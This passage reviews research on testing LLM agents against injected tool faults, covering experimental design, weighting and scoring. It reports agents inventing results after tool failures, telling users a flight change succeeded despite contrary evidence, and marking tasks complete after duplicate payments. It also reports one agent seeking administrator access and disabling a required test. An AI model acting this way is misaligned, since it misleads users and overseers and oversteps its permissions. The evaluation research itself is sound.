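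*Hell or High Water* also includes questions with no working route. Llama 3.3 often gave up on them before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. On a task lasting days, that persistence could waste a lot of time and money.

Faults can also affect the language model itself. Tan, Sun and colleagues' 2026 tool AgentChaos intercepts a model's responses before they reach the rest of the agent and can, for example, cut them off after 30% of their length. Truncated responses did more harm than crashes. The surrounding software detects a crash and tries again, but it often passes on a truncated response as if it were complete.

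AgentChaos also combines faults, for example by delaying a response and then returning an error. Combined faults reduced the success rate of one multi-agent coding system by up to 86 percentage points. The largest drop from a fault that recurred on every call was 62 points.

Overlapping faults would be fairly common in long runs. In the three-state example with r = 0.25, if a tool failed at a random moment, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that the agent had not yet repaired an earlier mistake. Tests that inject one fault into an otherwise clean run mostly miss this situation.

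*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into systems of several cooperating agents. Its 15 fault types include deleting part of an agent's conversation history, changing the parameters of a tool call, and sending a message back to its sender. Lost history is especially relevant to long runs, because the harness often has to shorten the record to fit the model's context. Both the model and the system's design affected the results. Systems that work in repeated loops neutralized over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse.

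### How often tools fail in real use

To weight faults by frequency, an evaluator needs to know how often each kind occurs. No one appears to have published how often tool calls fail in real use, let alone separate rates for explicit and silent faults. The closest published figures measure other things.

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to examine about 42,800 real sessions with coding agents at Meta and found repeated tool-call failures in 14% of them. But its definition of these failures mainly covers the agent's own mistakes, such as wrong parameters that it doesn't correct, and the 14% is a share of sessions, not of tool calls.

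In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, between 2.3% and 12% of tool calls returned an error, depending on the model, and the agents recovered from most of these errors in the same run. Many errors came from bugs in scripts that the agents had written, which may explain why the rate varied so much between models. Datadog (2026) reported that about 5% of requests to AI models in production fail, and that capacity limits cause nearly 60% of those failures. Tool calls in production may fail more or less often than these requests.

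Bug reports give some idea of which faults are common. Iannillo and colleagues collected discussions from 1,774 public repositories of tool software and used an AI model to classify them. Of the 13,824 faults they used to set the mix of faults in their tests, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed answers, and 9.7% were delayed or missing replies. About 91% were permanent.

These shares probably differ from what agents meet in deployment. People rarely report a fault that disappears on the second try, and they can't report one they never notice, so transient and silent faults are likely to be underrepresented. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat the mix as a stress test. Under this mix, agents still completed 93% of runs, but their average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) also counts GitHub records. It reports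 315 failures of external tools and 178 cases of agents misusing tools, and likewise warns that the counts don't show how often each occurs.

An organisation that already runs agents can estimate fault rates better from its own records. Its logs show how often tools return errors. To estimate the rate of silent faults, it could check the answers from a random sample of successful calls against the original source. If 1,000 checks found nothing wrong, it could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of calls return a silent fault. At that limit, a run with 1,000 calls would still contain three silent faults on average.

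### Weighting the faults

Without good data on how often each fault occurs, the obvious choice is to count every type equally. The score then depends on how the designer divided faults into types. Four of AgentCheck's twelve types are attacks and one is a timeout, so attacks make up a third of the score and timeouts a twelfth. If its designers had split timeouts into short and long ones, timeouts would have counted nearly twice as much.

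The mix of faults can also hide differences in recovery. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested three scripted programs, not language models, on four kinds of fault. All three succeeded on about half the tasks with timeouts or changed tool formats and on none with authorization failures or rate limits, so each scored 25% overall. But two recovered from about half of the timeouts and format changes, while the third recovered from none.

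Different weights can even reverse the ranking of two agents. In AgentCheck, GPT-4.1 mini handled all ten timeouts correctly but only three of ten contradictions between tools. Llama 3.3 70B handled three timeouts and seven contradictions. Suppose that timeouts are nine times as common as contradictions, and that a mishandled contradiction does 20 times as much damage as a mishandled timeout. Both numbers are illustrations. The weighted share of faults that each agent mishandles is then:

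| Weighting | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35% | 50% |
| By frequency | 7% | 66% |
| By damage | 67% | 32% |
| By frequency and damage | 48% | 42% |

In the last row, for example, 100 faults would include 90 timeouts and 10 contradictions. GPT-4.1 mini would mishandle seven contradictions, for total damage of 7 × 20 = 140. Llama would mishandle 63 timeouts and three contradictions, for 63 + 3 × 20 = 123. Dividing each total by the maximum possible damage, 90 + 10 × 20 = 290, gives 48% and 42%. Llama does better when a mishandled contradiction is more than about 16 times as damaging as a mishandled timeout.

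Ten scenarios are too few to tell which agent handles contradictions better. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five.

To forecast success on long runs, an evaluator should weight each fault by its frequency multiplied by the chance that it makes the run fail if the agent doesn't repair it. The evaluator can estimate that chance by comparing runs in which the agent missed the fault with fault-free runs of the same tasks. Deciding whether to deploy an agent may require different weights, since deleting a customer's records is worse than failing to finish a report.

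A fault's weight doesn't have to match its share of the trials. If 400 trials followed the mix in the bug reports, only about 76 would test wrong or malformed answers. Raising that number to 200 would measure recovery more precisely for faults that agents handle badly, and the evaluator could still weight the results by each fault's frequency afterwards. Publishing results for each fault would let other organisations apply weights that fit their own tools.

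## Injecting a fault and running the comparison

After choosing a fault, the evaluator inserts it into a run and compares the outcome with runs that had no fault. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) did this with 24 tasks, six models and four kinds of fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a silently altered result. A fifth of its 1,920 trials had no fault.

### Building the test

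The evaluator first wraps the tools, so that every call passes through code that can change the reply. This simplified pseudocode injects a fault that affects a single call:

```
run(agent, task, fault, target_step):
    environment = fresh copy of the task
    fired_at = none
    for each tool call, numbered by step:
        if fault is set, and fired_at is none,
           and step >= target_step, and the fault fits this call:
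            fired_at = step
            if the fault is explicit:
                result = error message      (the call does not run)
            else:
                result = altered copy of environment.execute(call)
        else:
            result = environment.execute(call)
        log the call and the result, then show the result to the agent
    return final state, log, fired_at

for each agent and each task in the frozen set:
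    run at least twice with no fault
    for each fault:
        run with the fault, and mark the trial if fired_at is none
```

If a fault lasts for more than one call, the wrapper also needs a rule for later calls. The injector in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) intercepts the first call that matches the target, and a separate rule determines how long the fault lasts.

The wrapper should return errors in the same form as the agent's normal harness. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) presented open-weight models with the same failures in different parts of the conversation. When an unfixable error stayed in the tool's reply, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped 95% of the time. When the harness instead deleted the failed call and described it in a note, the model stopped only 2% of the time, even though the note included a warning that retrying wouldn't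 help.

Next, the evaluator settles on a fixed set of tasks. Kraishan started with 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated environments such as a file system and a trading account. Of these, 312 ran locally, had three to ten user turns and came with a known solution. Kraishan sampled 24 of them, balanced across types of environment, and fixed the list before the first trial. An evaluator who could swap tasks later might end up keeping the ones on which the faults had the expected effect.

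The experimenter must also choose where in the run to inject the fault. Kraishan aimed for the middle by injecting it into the first suitable call at or after step T/2, rounded down, where T is the number of user turns. But the tasks had a median of five turns, while their reference solutions had a median of seven calls, so most faults came early. The median fault came at step 3, and 42% came at step 1 or 2. Counting the calls in a clean run would locate the middle better.

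Recovery also depends on when the fault occurs during a call. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 in a harness that simply repeated failed calls. On tasks they completed when no fault was injected, the agents recovered 78% of the time if the call failed just before a write. They recovered only 21% of the time if the write went through but the confirmation was lost, largely because repeating the call often performed the action twice.

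Kraishan's faults occur once per run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) instead gives every call the same chance of a fault. If that chance is 20%, the probability of at least one fault is 49% in a run of three calls and 89% in a run of ten. Longer tasks would therefore look harder partly because they contain more faults.

The evaluator must then confirm that the fault fired. In Kraishan's trials, timeout faults fired 99% of the time and altered-result faults 97%, but missing-tool faults fired only 71% of the time and renamed-parameter faults 74%, because some agents never called the affected tool. Kraishan excluded the 226 trials in which the fault did not fire, which left 1,694. This was necessary, but the remaining missing-tool trials include only those in which the agent chose the expected tool. A fairer baseline would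 use only clean runs in which the agent called the same tool.

The log has to record each injection, because the outcome alone can't show that the fault fired. Xu (2026) studied interrupted tool calls in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, but the first set of records couldn't show whether a reply had been lost or only delayed, so Xu had to run a second experiment that logged each injection.

Kraishan also tested the wrapper on every task before collecting data. The test checked that clean runs contained no injected faults, that each fault fired exactly once and no earlier than planned, and that altering a result left the environment unchanged.

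Finally, the agent needs a way to recover. After a timeout, Kraishan's tools worked normally again, so a retry could succeed. But retrying couldn't restore a lost tool, and an agent without a substitute might have had no way to reach the same end state. An evaluator who doesn't check whether recovery is possible will count impossible repairs as the agent's failures when calculating the recovery rate.

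One way to check whether an error can be repaired is to carry out a repair before testing any agent. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) tried this in *SecondChance* on 129 errors that agents had made. They found a working repair for 57 and proved from the environments' code that 15 had none. The other 57 remained uncertain. Agents later corrected none of the 15 unrepairable errors and only four of the uncertain ones.

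### What Kraishan found

To measure detection, an AI judge read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether the trial contained a fault. The judge agreed with a human on 86% of the 92 trials they both labelled. Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a clean run by the same model on the same task.

| Condition | Trials analysed | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a clean run |
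|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 384 | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silently altered result | 374 | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit faults and 58.8% of trials with silent ones. Timeouts and altered results give the cleanest comparison because both occurred at a median of step 2, while the other two faults occurred at a median of step 5.

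The 26.8% for clean runs covers only the 306 trials in which the call that the judge examined succeeded, so it measures false alarms. Some of the 58.8% must also be false alarms that coincided with a fault. If false alarms were equally common in faulted runs, agents would have caught only about 44% of the silent faults that they wouldn't have flagged anyway.

The six models were three pairs, one each from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem before acting, and an instruct model, which doesn't. The reasoning models treated faulty results as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the instruct models, yet changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

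These results don't show that reasoning makes agents less observant, because the judge counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, and a reasoning model may notice a problem and change course without saying so. The detection gap was 16.6 points for Qwen3, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and only the Qwen3 result held up in every analysis. DeepSeek's reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't run.

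Kraishan then added a line to the Claude models' prompt asking them to check whether each result was what they expected. It had no measurable effect. Detection rose by 0.6 points for the instruct model and 2.5 for the reasoning model, both differences small enough to be chance, and detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. But in ToolMaze, a warning about faulty tools greatly improved success with silent faults. The wording may explain the difference, since Kraishan's line didn't say that the tools were unreliable. With only two models from one family, the result is also weak evidence about prompts in general.

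Agents that noticed a fault recovered more often than agents that missed a fault of the same kind, although the link was no longer clear once Kraishan also accounted for which model was running. Across all faults, the recovery rate was 55.6% when agents noticed and 55.7% when they didn't. Pooling the faults hid any benefit of noticing because silent faults were the hardest to notice but rarely changed the end state.

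The percentages probably don't describe current agents, because the six models are now old, small or both. Each trial had a limit of 15 tool calls, which 27% of all trials and 23% of clean ones reached, so some agents may have run out of calls before they could finish a repair. Because most faults came early, the agents had little earlier work to protect or check a result against. The study can't show how they would handle a fault after hundreds of steps.

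### Why one clean run isn't enough

Even with no fault, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 84.4% for the Claude instruct model to 41.7% for three of the others. Timeouts would seem to prevent recovery in 40% of trials if this baseline were ignored, but their apparent effect is less than four percentage points once it is taken into account.

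Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The other three faults may have lowered it too, but the study was too small to detect a modest effect. With 380 independent trials per condition, an evaluator would have about an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point drop from 63.3%. Detecting a four-point drop as reliably would take about 2,300 trials per condition. Kraishan's trials repeated the same 24 tasks, so they provided less information than the same number of independent trials would have.

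A test that can't detect a four-point loss also can't show that an agent leaves fewer than 1% of its errors unrepaired, which a long run may require.

The end state also may not show all the damage. If an agent reads a wrong number and reports it to the user, the environment may look exactly as it would after a clean run. The altered results in Kraishan's study may therefore have done more harm than the 60.4% reflects.

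Improvements can be hard to measure this way, as Woo and colleagues found on the same 24 tasks. They built a layer that detects failed calls and instructs the agent to retry, change the call or stop. On ToolMaze, it raised success with explicit faults by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. On Kraishan's tasks, it had no measurable effect. Most of the faults there had barely changed the end state, so there was little damage to prevent, and the layer included no instructions for the missing tool, the fault with the most room for improvement.

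An agent's success rate can vary between runs even at a temperature of 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next token and so behave identically each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found this when they ran three models in two harnesses on 500 software bugs, ten times in each setup. The variation arose partly because the software that runs a model can introduce small numerical differences. Across all setups, the gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

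Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, so a clean run and a faulted run may be following different plans before the fault occurs. To guard against this, Sah and colleagues gave both runs in each pair the same random seed. In three follow-up experiments, they also checked 5,032 pairs, and the prompts in every pair matched until the fault.

They counted recovery only when the clean run had succeeded, so that an agent wouldn't be penalized for failing a task it couldn't do anyway. In their main experiment, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of clean runs. When a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the models recovered in 46.7% of the pairs whose clean run had succeeded.

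This method still needs a second clean run. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success each time it tries a task, and the fault does no harm. The clean run succeeds in half of the pairs, and the faulted run fails in half of those, so the recovery rate is 50% even though the fault caused none of the failures. A second clean run would also succeed only 50% of the time after a successful first one, which would show that 50% was the highest recovery rate to expect.

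### Why recovery rates from ordinary runs mislead

An evaluator could avoid injection by waiting for agents to make their own mistakes and counting how many they fix. But agents make different mistakes, on different tasks and with different amounts of time left. If a stronger agent's remaining mistakes are mostly hard ones, as the comparison of self-correcting models suggested, its recovery rate can be lower even if it is better at repairing both kinds. These numbers are an illustration:

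| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy mistakes repaired | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard mistakes repaired | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All mistakes repaired | 78 of 100 (78%) | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| Mistakes left unrepaired | 22 | 13 |

Agent B makes fewer mistakes, repairs each kind more often and leaves fewer unrepaired, but agent A has the higher overall recovery rate.

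The better agent can still have the higher recovery rate. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet work, MiniMax M2.5 encountered errors in 62% to 88% of tasks, depending on the category, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 16% to 67%. In the financial modeling tasks where each agent encountered an error, Opus produced a correct final result 45% of the time and MiniMax 9%. These two rates cover different sets of tasks, so if Opus mainly encountered errors on the harder ones, the gap understates its advantage.

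There may also be very few errors, or none, from which to calculate a recovery rate. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, tested Qwen3.8-27B on workflows that transform tables in 16 steps. When the prompt showed the contents of every table so far, all 20 runs contained at least one rejected call, and 16 finished, a recovery rate of 80%. When it showed only the tables needed for the next step, the recovery rate rose to 100%, but only two runs contained a rejected call. Versions of the model that Nie and colleagues had trained on these workflows made no rejected calls, so they had no recovery rate.

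### Giving every agent the same error

An evaluator can compare recovery fairly by putting every agent in the same situation with the same error. Nie and colleagues did this with two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They had trained one on prompts that showed every table (the full view) and the other on prompts that showed only the tables needed next (the compact view).

In each run, the evaluator carried out the first four steps correctly and then issued the same invalid call. The environment rejected the call, which used up one of the 32 allowed calls but changed nothing else. The agent then took over with 27 calls left and 12 steps to complete. Nie and colleagues tested both versions in both views, on the same 50 workflows each time. They also ran the workflows from the beginning without the injected error:

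| Trained on | Tested on | Finished after the injected error | Finished without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | Full view | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Full view | Compact view | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Compact view | Full view | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Compact view | Compact view | 49 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

The difference between 0 and 50 can't come from the error or the remaining budget, since both were the same. It doesn't seem to come from recovery either. The last column shows that the version trained on the compact view failed every workflow in the full view even without the injected error, so it apparently couldn't do the task in that form.

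A run with a matched error therefore needs to be compared with a matched clean run. Ideally, the clean run would start after the same four correct steps, with the same 27 calls left and no rejected call. Nie and colleagues' runs without the error were close to this, but they started from the first step with all 32 calls.

The error was also mild, since the agent only had to ignore it and continue. Where agents finished all 50 workflows, they used exactly 12 calls for the 12 remaining steps. Even a perfect score in 50 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 6%, which is far too high for a long run.

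For more harmful errors, evaluators can give every agent the same starting point by saving the environment and conversation immediately after one agent makes a mistake, then restoring both for every other agent. Dokme and colleagues did this for the errors in their study and verified each restored copy before the agent acted.

For 18 of these errors, they also measured how much correcting the error helped. Ten open-weight models continued without assistance in one set of runs, and after the harness had corrected the error in another. The models completed the task 44 percentage points more often with the correction (95% confidence interval 30 to 60 points).

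The models almost never corrected these errors without help, so the difference is a rough estimate of how often an unrepaired error makes a run fail. A forecast needs this rate as the weight for each kind of fault. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the model undid the correction at least once in 20 of the 180 corrected runs.

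## Scoring detection and recovery

A single recovery rate hides important differences between faulted runs. An agent may notice a fault only after acting on it, and a repair may leave the user worse off than the fault did. Evaluators therefore need to check, for each run, whether the agent could have noticed the fault, whether it did, whether it repaired the state, and whether the repair did harm.

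Suppose a user asks an airline's agent to move a reservation to another flight. The agent calls the update tool, which reports success, but an injected fault has blocked the change and the reservation still shows the old flight. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests this fault and describes two runs. In one, the agent told the user that the change was complete and then read the reservation. In the other, the agent read the reservation first, saw the old flight, and still told the user that the change was complete.

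### Could the agent have noticed?

To tell such runs apart, He and colleagues record when evidence against the false message first reaches the agent, and when the agent first uses the affected fact in a message or an action. A call that only checks the fact doesn't count as a use. The order of the two events determines what an evaluator can conclude if the agent relied on the false message:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | What the evaluator can conclude |
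|---|---|
| Before first use | The agent overlooked or disregarded evidence it already had |
| After first use | The agent acted without checking, and its later behaviour shows whether it corrected itself |
| Never | The agent acted without checking, and the run can't show how it would have treated the evidence |

The evidence must come from an authoritative source that the fault didn't alter, and must concern the same reservation and the same request. Combined with what the agent already knows, it must be enough to contradict the message. A copy of the reservation from before the update would not qualify.

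He et al. included a case only after confirming that an agent could get this evidence with its ordinary tools before it had to use the fact.

Five models attempted tasks with the blocked flight change, for a total of 141 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Relied on the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | 57 | 17 |
| After first use | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

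Agents relied on the false message in 101 runs, or 72%. They eventually saw the unchanged reservation in 44 of those runs, but saw it before first relying on the message in only 17. The 72% measures how often this fault misleads agents, so it is the rate to use in a forecast. Agents disregarded evidence less often, in 17 out of 57 runs, or 30%.

Two models with the same score can need different fixes. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false message in every run. DeepSeek never reread the reservation, while Terra usually did, but only after it had used the false information. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message once.

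The interface also affects whether agents check. In a separate comparison of 115 pairs of runs, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the reservation back. Without the cue, agents read it back in 18 runs rather than 61, and relied on the false message in all 115 rather than 76.

Agents can fail to act on evidence of an error even when a tool's reply shows it. Another fault moved a trip's return date to before the outbound flight, and the reply showed both dates. Agents used the impossible date in all 149 runs.

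### Correcting the claim and correcting the booking

After a flight change is blocked, an agent can recover by not claiming that the change succeeded, by later withdrawing such a claim, or by moving the reservation. He et al. call these prevention, revision and repair, and recommend reporting them separately.

Scoring the same runs on prevention and on revision gave opposite impressions. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had dropped the false claim by the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had seen the evidence in time and still made the claim, it was still standing by it at the end. An evaluator who read only the final messages would conclude that the late group had recovered well, although those agents had already acted on false information. The group of 17 is also a biased sample, because it excludes agents that understood the evidence in time and avoided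 the mistake.

Neither result shows whether the user got the new flight. To measure repair, the evaluator has to read the airline's database at the end of the run and compare it with the database at the end of a clean run.

AI judges are a poor substitute for such records. He et al. gave one judge the full run and a description of the fault, then compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers. The judge identified the exact step where the agent first relied on the fault in only 49% of cases. It also wrongly marked the agent as relying on the fault in 16 of the 20 runs it judged where the agent had not.

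The choice of scoring method can hide most of a fault's effect. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one value in an agent's first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London, and compared 1,085 faulted runs with clean runs of the same tasks. The fault raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points when a program scored the runs by checking the tools called, the values sent, the resulting state and the answer. When a panel of three AI judges scored them, the increase was 2.5 points, which could be chance. The comparison was unfair to the judges because their reference texts described what the user wanted but didn't give the right answer. However, many benchmarks use such references.

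Gurram's data also show why an evaluator must confirm that a fault fired. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate was about 95% with or without the fault, but the model executed no tools in 165 of its 175 faulted runs.

### Rescue and harm

An agent that succeeds after a recovery step might have succeeded without it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* by pausing each run at one point and continuing it from the same state both with and without a recovery step. They call it a rescue if the run succeeds only with the step, and a harm if it succeeds only without it. The average effect of the step is the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

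The agent, Qwen3-14B, did household tasks in a text-based simulation. A quarter of the way through each run, the harness either showed it the current observation or replaced that with one from two actions earlier. The recovery step, called a refresh, was an extra "look" action that returned the current scene. These are the results for 106 tasks:

| What the agent had seen | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate |
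|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Observation from two actions earlier | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Either average could be due to chance, but a refresh changed many more outcomes than the averages suggest. With the old observation, it changed 27 outcomes for a net gain of seven. If these counts matched the true rates, refreshing every run would complete more tasks overall only when more than about 36% of runs contained an old observation, because a refresh gained seven tasks per 106 faulted runs and lost four per 106 clean ones.

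This is a reason to refresh selectively. Xiao and colleagues trained three simple statistical models to estimate the chance that the agent had seen a wrong observation, its chance of success if it continued, and its chance of success after a refresh. The harness refreshed only when a wrong observation and a failure both looked likely enough and the expected benefit outweighed the risk. They tested this rule on 75 new tasks under four conditions: the observation was current, one action old, two actions old, or missing.

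Across the 300 runs, the rule raised success from 70.33% without any refresh to 73.33%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. It never refreshed a run whose observation was already current. A simpler rule that looked only for signs of an error refreshed about as often and raised success by 2.00 points, rescuing 6 runs and harming none. The difference between the two rules could be due to chance, so predicting whether a refresh will help may add little beyond detecting the error.

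A rescue doesn't prove that the agent learned anything from the new observation. In a separate test, a full refresh rescued ten tasks, and eight of them also succeeded when the harness made the same query but hid the result from the agent. Scoring every rescue as a detected fault would therefore overstate detection.

In the airline example, a harness could make the agent read the reservation after every update. A run would then recover from a blocked change if the agent saw the old flight and repeated the change. But if the reservation page were slow to update, the agent might do harm by repeating a change that had already gone through.

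### When persistence undoes a success

Over-persistence means continuing to act when further action can't help or puts finished work at risk. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, found signs of it in command-line agents. They trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's recorded runs, with a different cutoff for each version: about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. The longer recordings included more late-stage work, such as recovering from failed commands. Each version then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

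The 12,000-token version succeeded 111 times and the 16,000-token version 110 times, but often on different tasks. With the 16,000-token version, 11 tasks gained 18 successes in total and 13 others lost 19. The largest gain was on a task to modernize a Fortran build, which rose from three successes in eight attempts to seven. The build has to fail before the agent can fix it, so persistence is essential.

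On a simple web-scraping task, the 8,000-token version succeeded in all eight attempts and the 16,000-token version succeeded in five. When the 16,000-token version failed, it had often written a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then either broken the script or kept making the same correction.

With eight attempts per task, either of these differences could be chance, and two sets of runs by the same model would also show some gains and losses. Dang and colleagues compared training methods and injected no faults, so their results don't show how often agents spoil a repair. But the failed scraping runs do show that an agent can reach a correct state and still fail, so an evaluator should record when the agent first repaired the error and whether the repair lasted until the end of the run.

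### Invented results

An agent can also appear to recover by making up what a failed tool should have returned. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. They injected nine types of fault and compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported the problem or gave no result. These are the outcomes of 2,100 faulted runs:

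| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

DeepSeek and Haiku were correct about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as many answers. This matters on a long task because someone can step in when an agent reports a failure, while later steps may build on a fabricated answer.

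The label "fabricated" covers both failing to notice a silent fault and giving an unsupported answer after an error message. The fabrication rate was highest, at 38.3%, when a tool returned only part of the data. In one such run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total. The correct total was $48,750. The agent missed the fault but did not invent any data. When the operating system denied access to a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. The agents that fabricated in these runs had received an error message, so their answers are closer to invention.

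The two mistakes respond to different remedies. Telling agents to report missing data and never make up a value cut fabrication after denied access from 15% to 6%, but made little difference when data was partial (38% before, 40% after). *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents asserted a missing value or invented a reason for withholding it in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut that rate to about a tenth. Agents that received a clear failure signal usually reported the failure honestly.

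In the airline example, an agent that trusts the success message and announces the new flight has missed a silent fault. If the agent instead tries to read the reservation, gets a timeout and still tells the user that it has confirmed the change, it has invented a result. An evaluator can distinguish these failures by searching the log for a tool result that supports each claim.

Kaynar and colleagues also found that the categories have to be simple. Two AI judges agreed on 67% of runs when they had to name the exact type of behaviour, such as a retry loop or drifting from the goal. They agreed on 94% of the same runs when they compared the answer with the truth and chose among the three outcomes in the table.

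### Repeated actions

An agent's attempt to recover from a fault can do more damage than the fault itself. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a task in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned a server error. In one run, the agent checked its payments, found the transfer and moved on. In another, it paid Alex again without checking. The extra $200 emptied the account, so the agent charged the last payment to the user's card. The benchmark's scoring missed the mistake because it checked only who had received money and whether each payment was $200.

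*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often agents duplicate an action, using nine models, six simulated services and 25,930 runs. The scoring program read a ledger of every action that had taken effect. It counted a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge has still been charged twice. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

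Whether an agent duplicated an action depended mostly on whether it could find out what had happened. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the original request was still on its way, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing, and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect.

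Li proves that checking alone can't prevent an agent from performing an action twice. The agent can't tell a lost request from a late one until the late one arrives. If it is to complete the task whenever a request is lost, it must eventually resend the request, and if the original was only late and arrives after that, the action happens twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows the longest possible delay.

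An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the service recognize a repeat and ignore it. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it when retrying.

Scoring retries is difficult because an agent can make a reasonable choice and still cause a duplicate, or retry carelessly without causing one. *RetryBench* (2026) scores the decision separately from the result. It checks whether the information visible to the agent justified a retry, then replays the same choice in every hidden situation that fits that information. The original action might have failed, still be running, or have finished without being visible yet. A retry that works in only one of these situations gets no credit for happening to succeed. Counting only duplicates would favour an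 agent that never retries, even when retrying is safe.

A forecast still needs the actual rate of duplicates, because a customer who pays twice loses the same amount whether or not the agent's choice was reasonable. Evaluators should report this rate as well as the score for the agent's choices.

Software that carries out an agent's actions can avoid duplicating an action after a crash and still fail to recover, as Xu showed in an experiment. The experiment used no live agents or payments, but replayed 96 stored model responses that added alerts, updated tickets or moved cases to a new stage. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, each of three simple versions of the software duplicated the action 117 times, while the full version never did. Xu then turned off only the step that checks the target system after a crash. The software still made no duplicates, but in all 100 trials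 in which the crash came just after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had taken place.

### When stopping is the right response

If an airline's system blocks every update and the agent has no other way to change the flight, the agent should leave the reservation unchanged and ask for help. ToolMaze counts this as recovery. AgentCheck passes it too, but also passes an agent that stops when a retry would have worked. To score a stop fairly, the evaluator has to know when the agent had enough evidence to justify stopping.

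Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, introduce ImpasseBench, which adds obstacles such as a read-only source folder to 102 software repair tasks. For each run that meets a lasting obstacle, they mark the step at which the agent has enough evidence that only outside help can restore progress. The first error is rarely enough, because the agent should also make reasonable checks and try to recover. Stopping before the marked step is a premature handoff, and continuing after it is over-persistence. Some obstacles disappear on a retry, so an agent that asks for help at every error also scores badly.

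The benchmark covers eight models and 19,371 runs. In runs where agents needed outside help, they collected enough evidence to recognize this 98.6% of the time, but in 33.5% they kept going until they had used all 80 steps. In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence by step 5 to know that only someone with higher privileges could make the source folder writable. It went on to seek administrator access and disable the test it was supposed to pass.

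Giving agents a tool to request human help cut the share of runs that used up all their steps from 34.0% to 6.7%, although it also led to a few premature handoffs. Much apparent poor judgement may therefore come from a harness that gives agents no acceptable way to stop.

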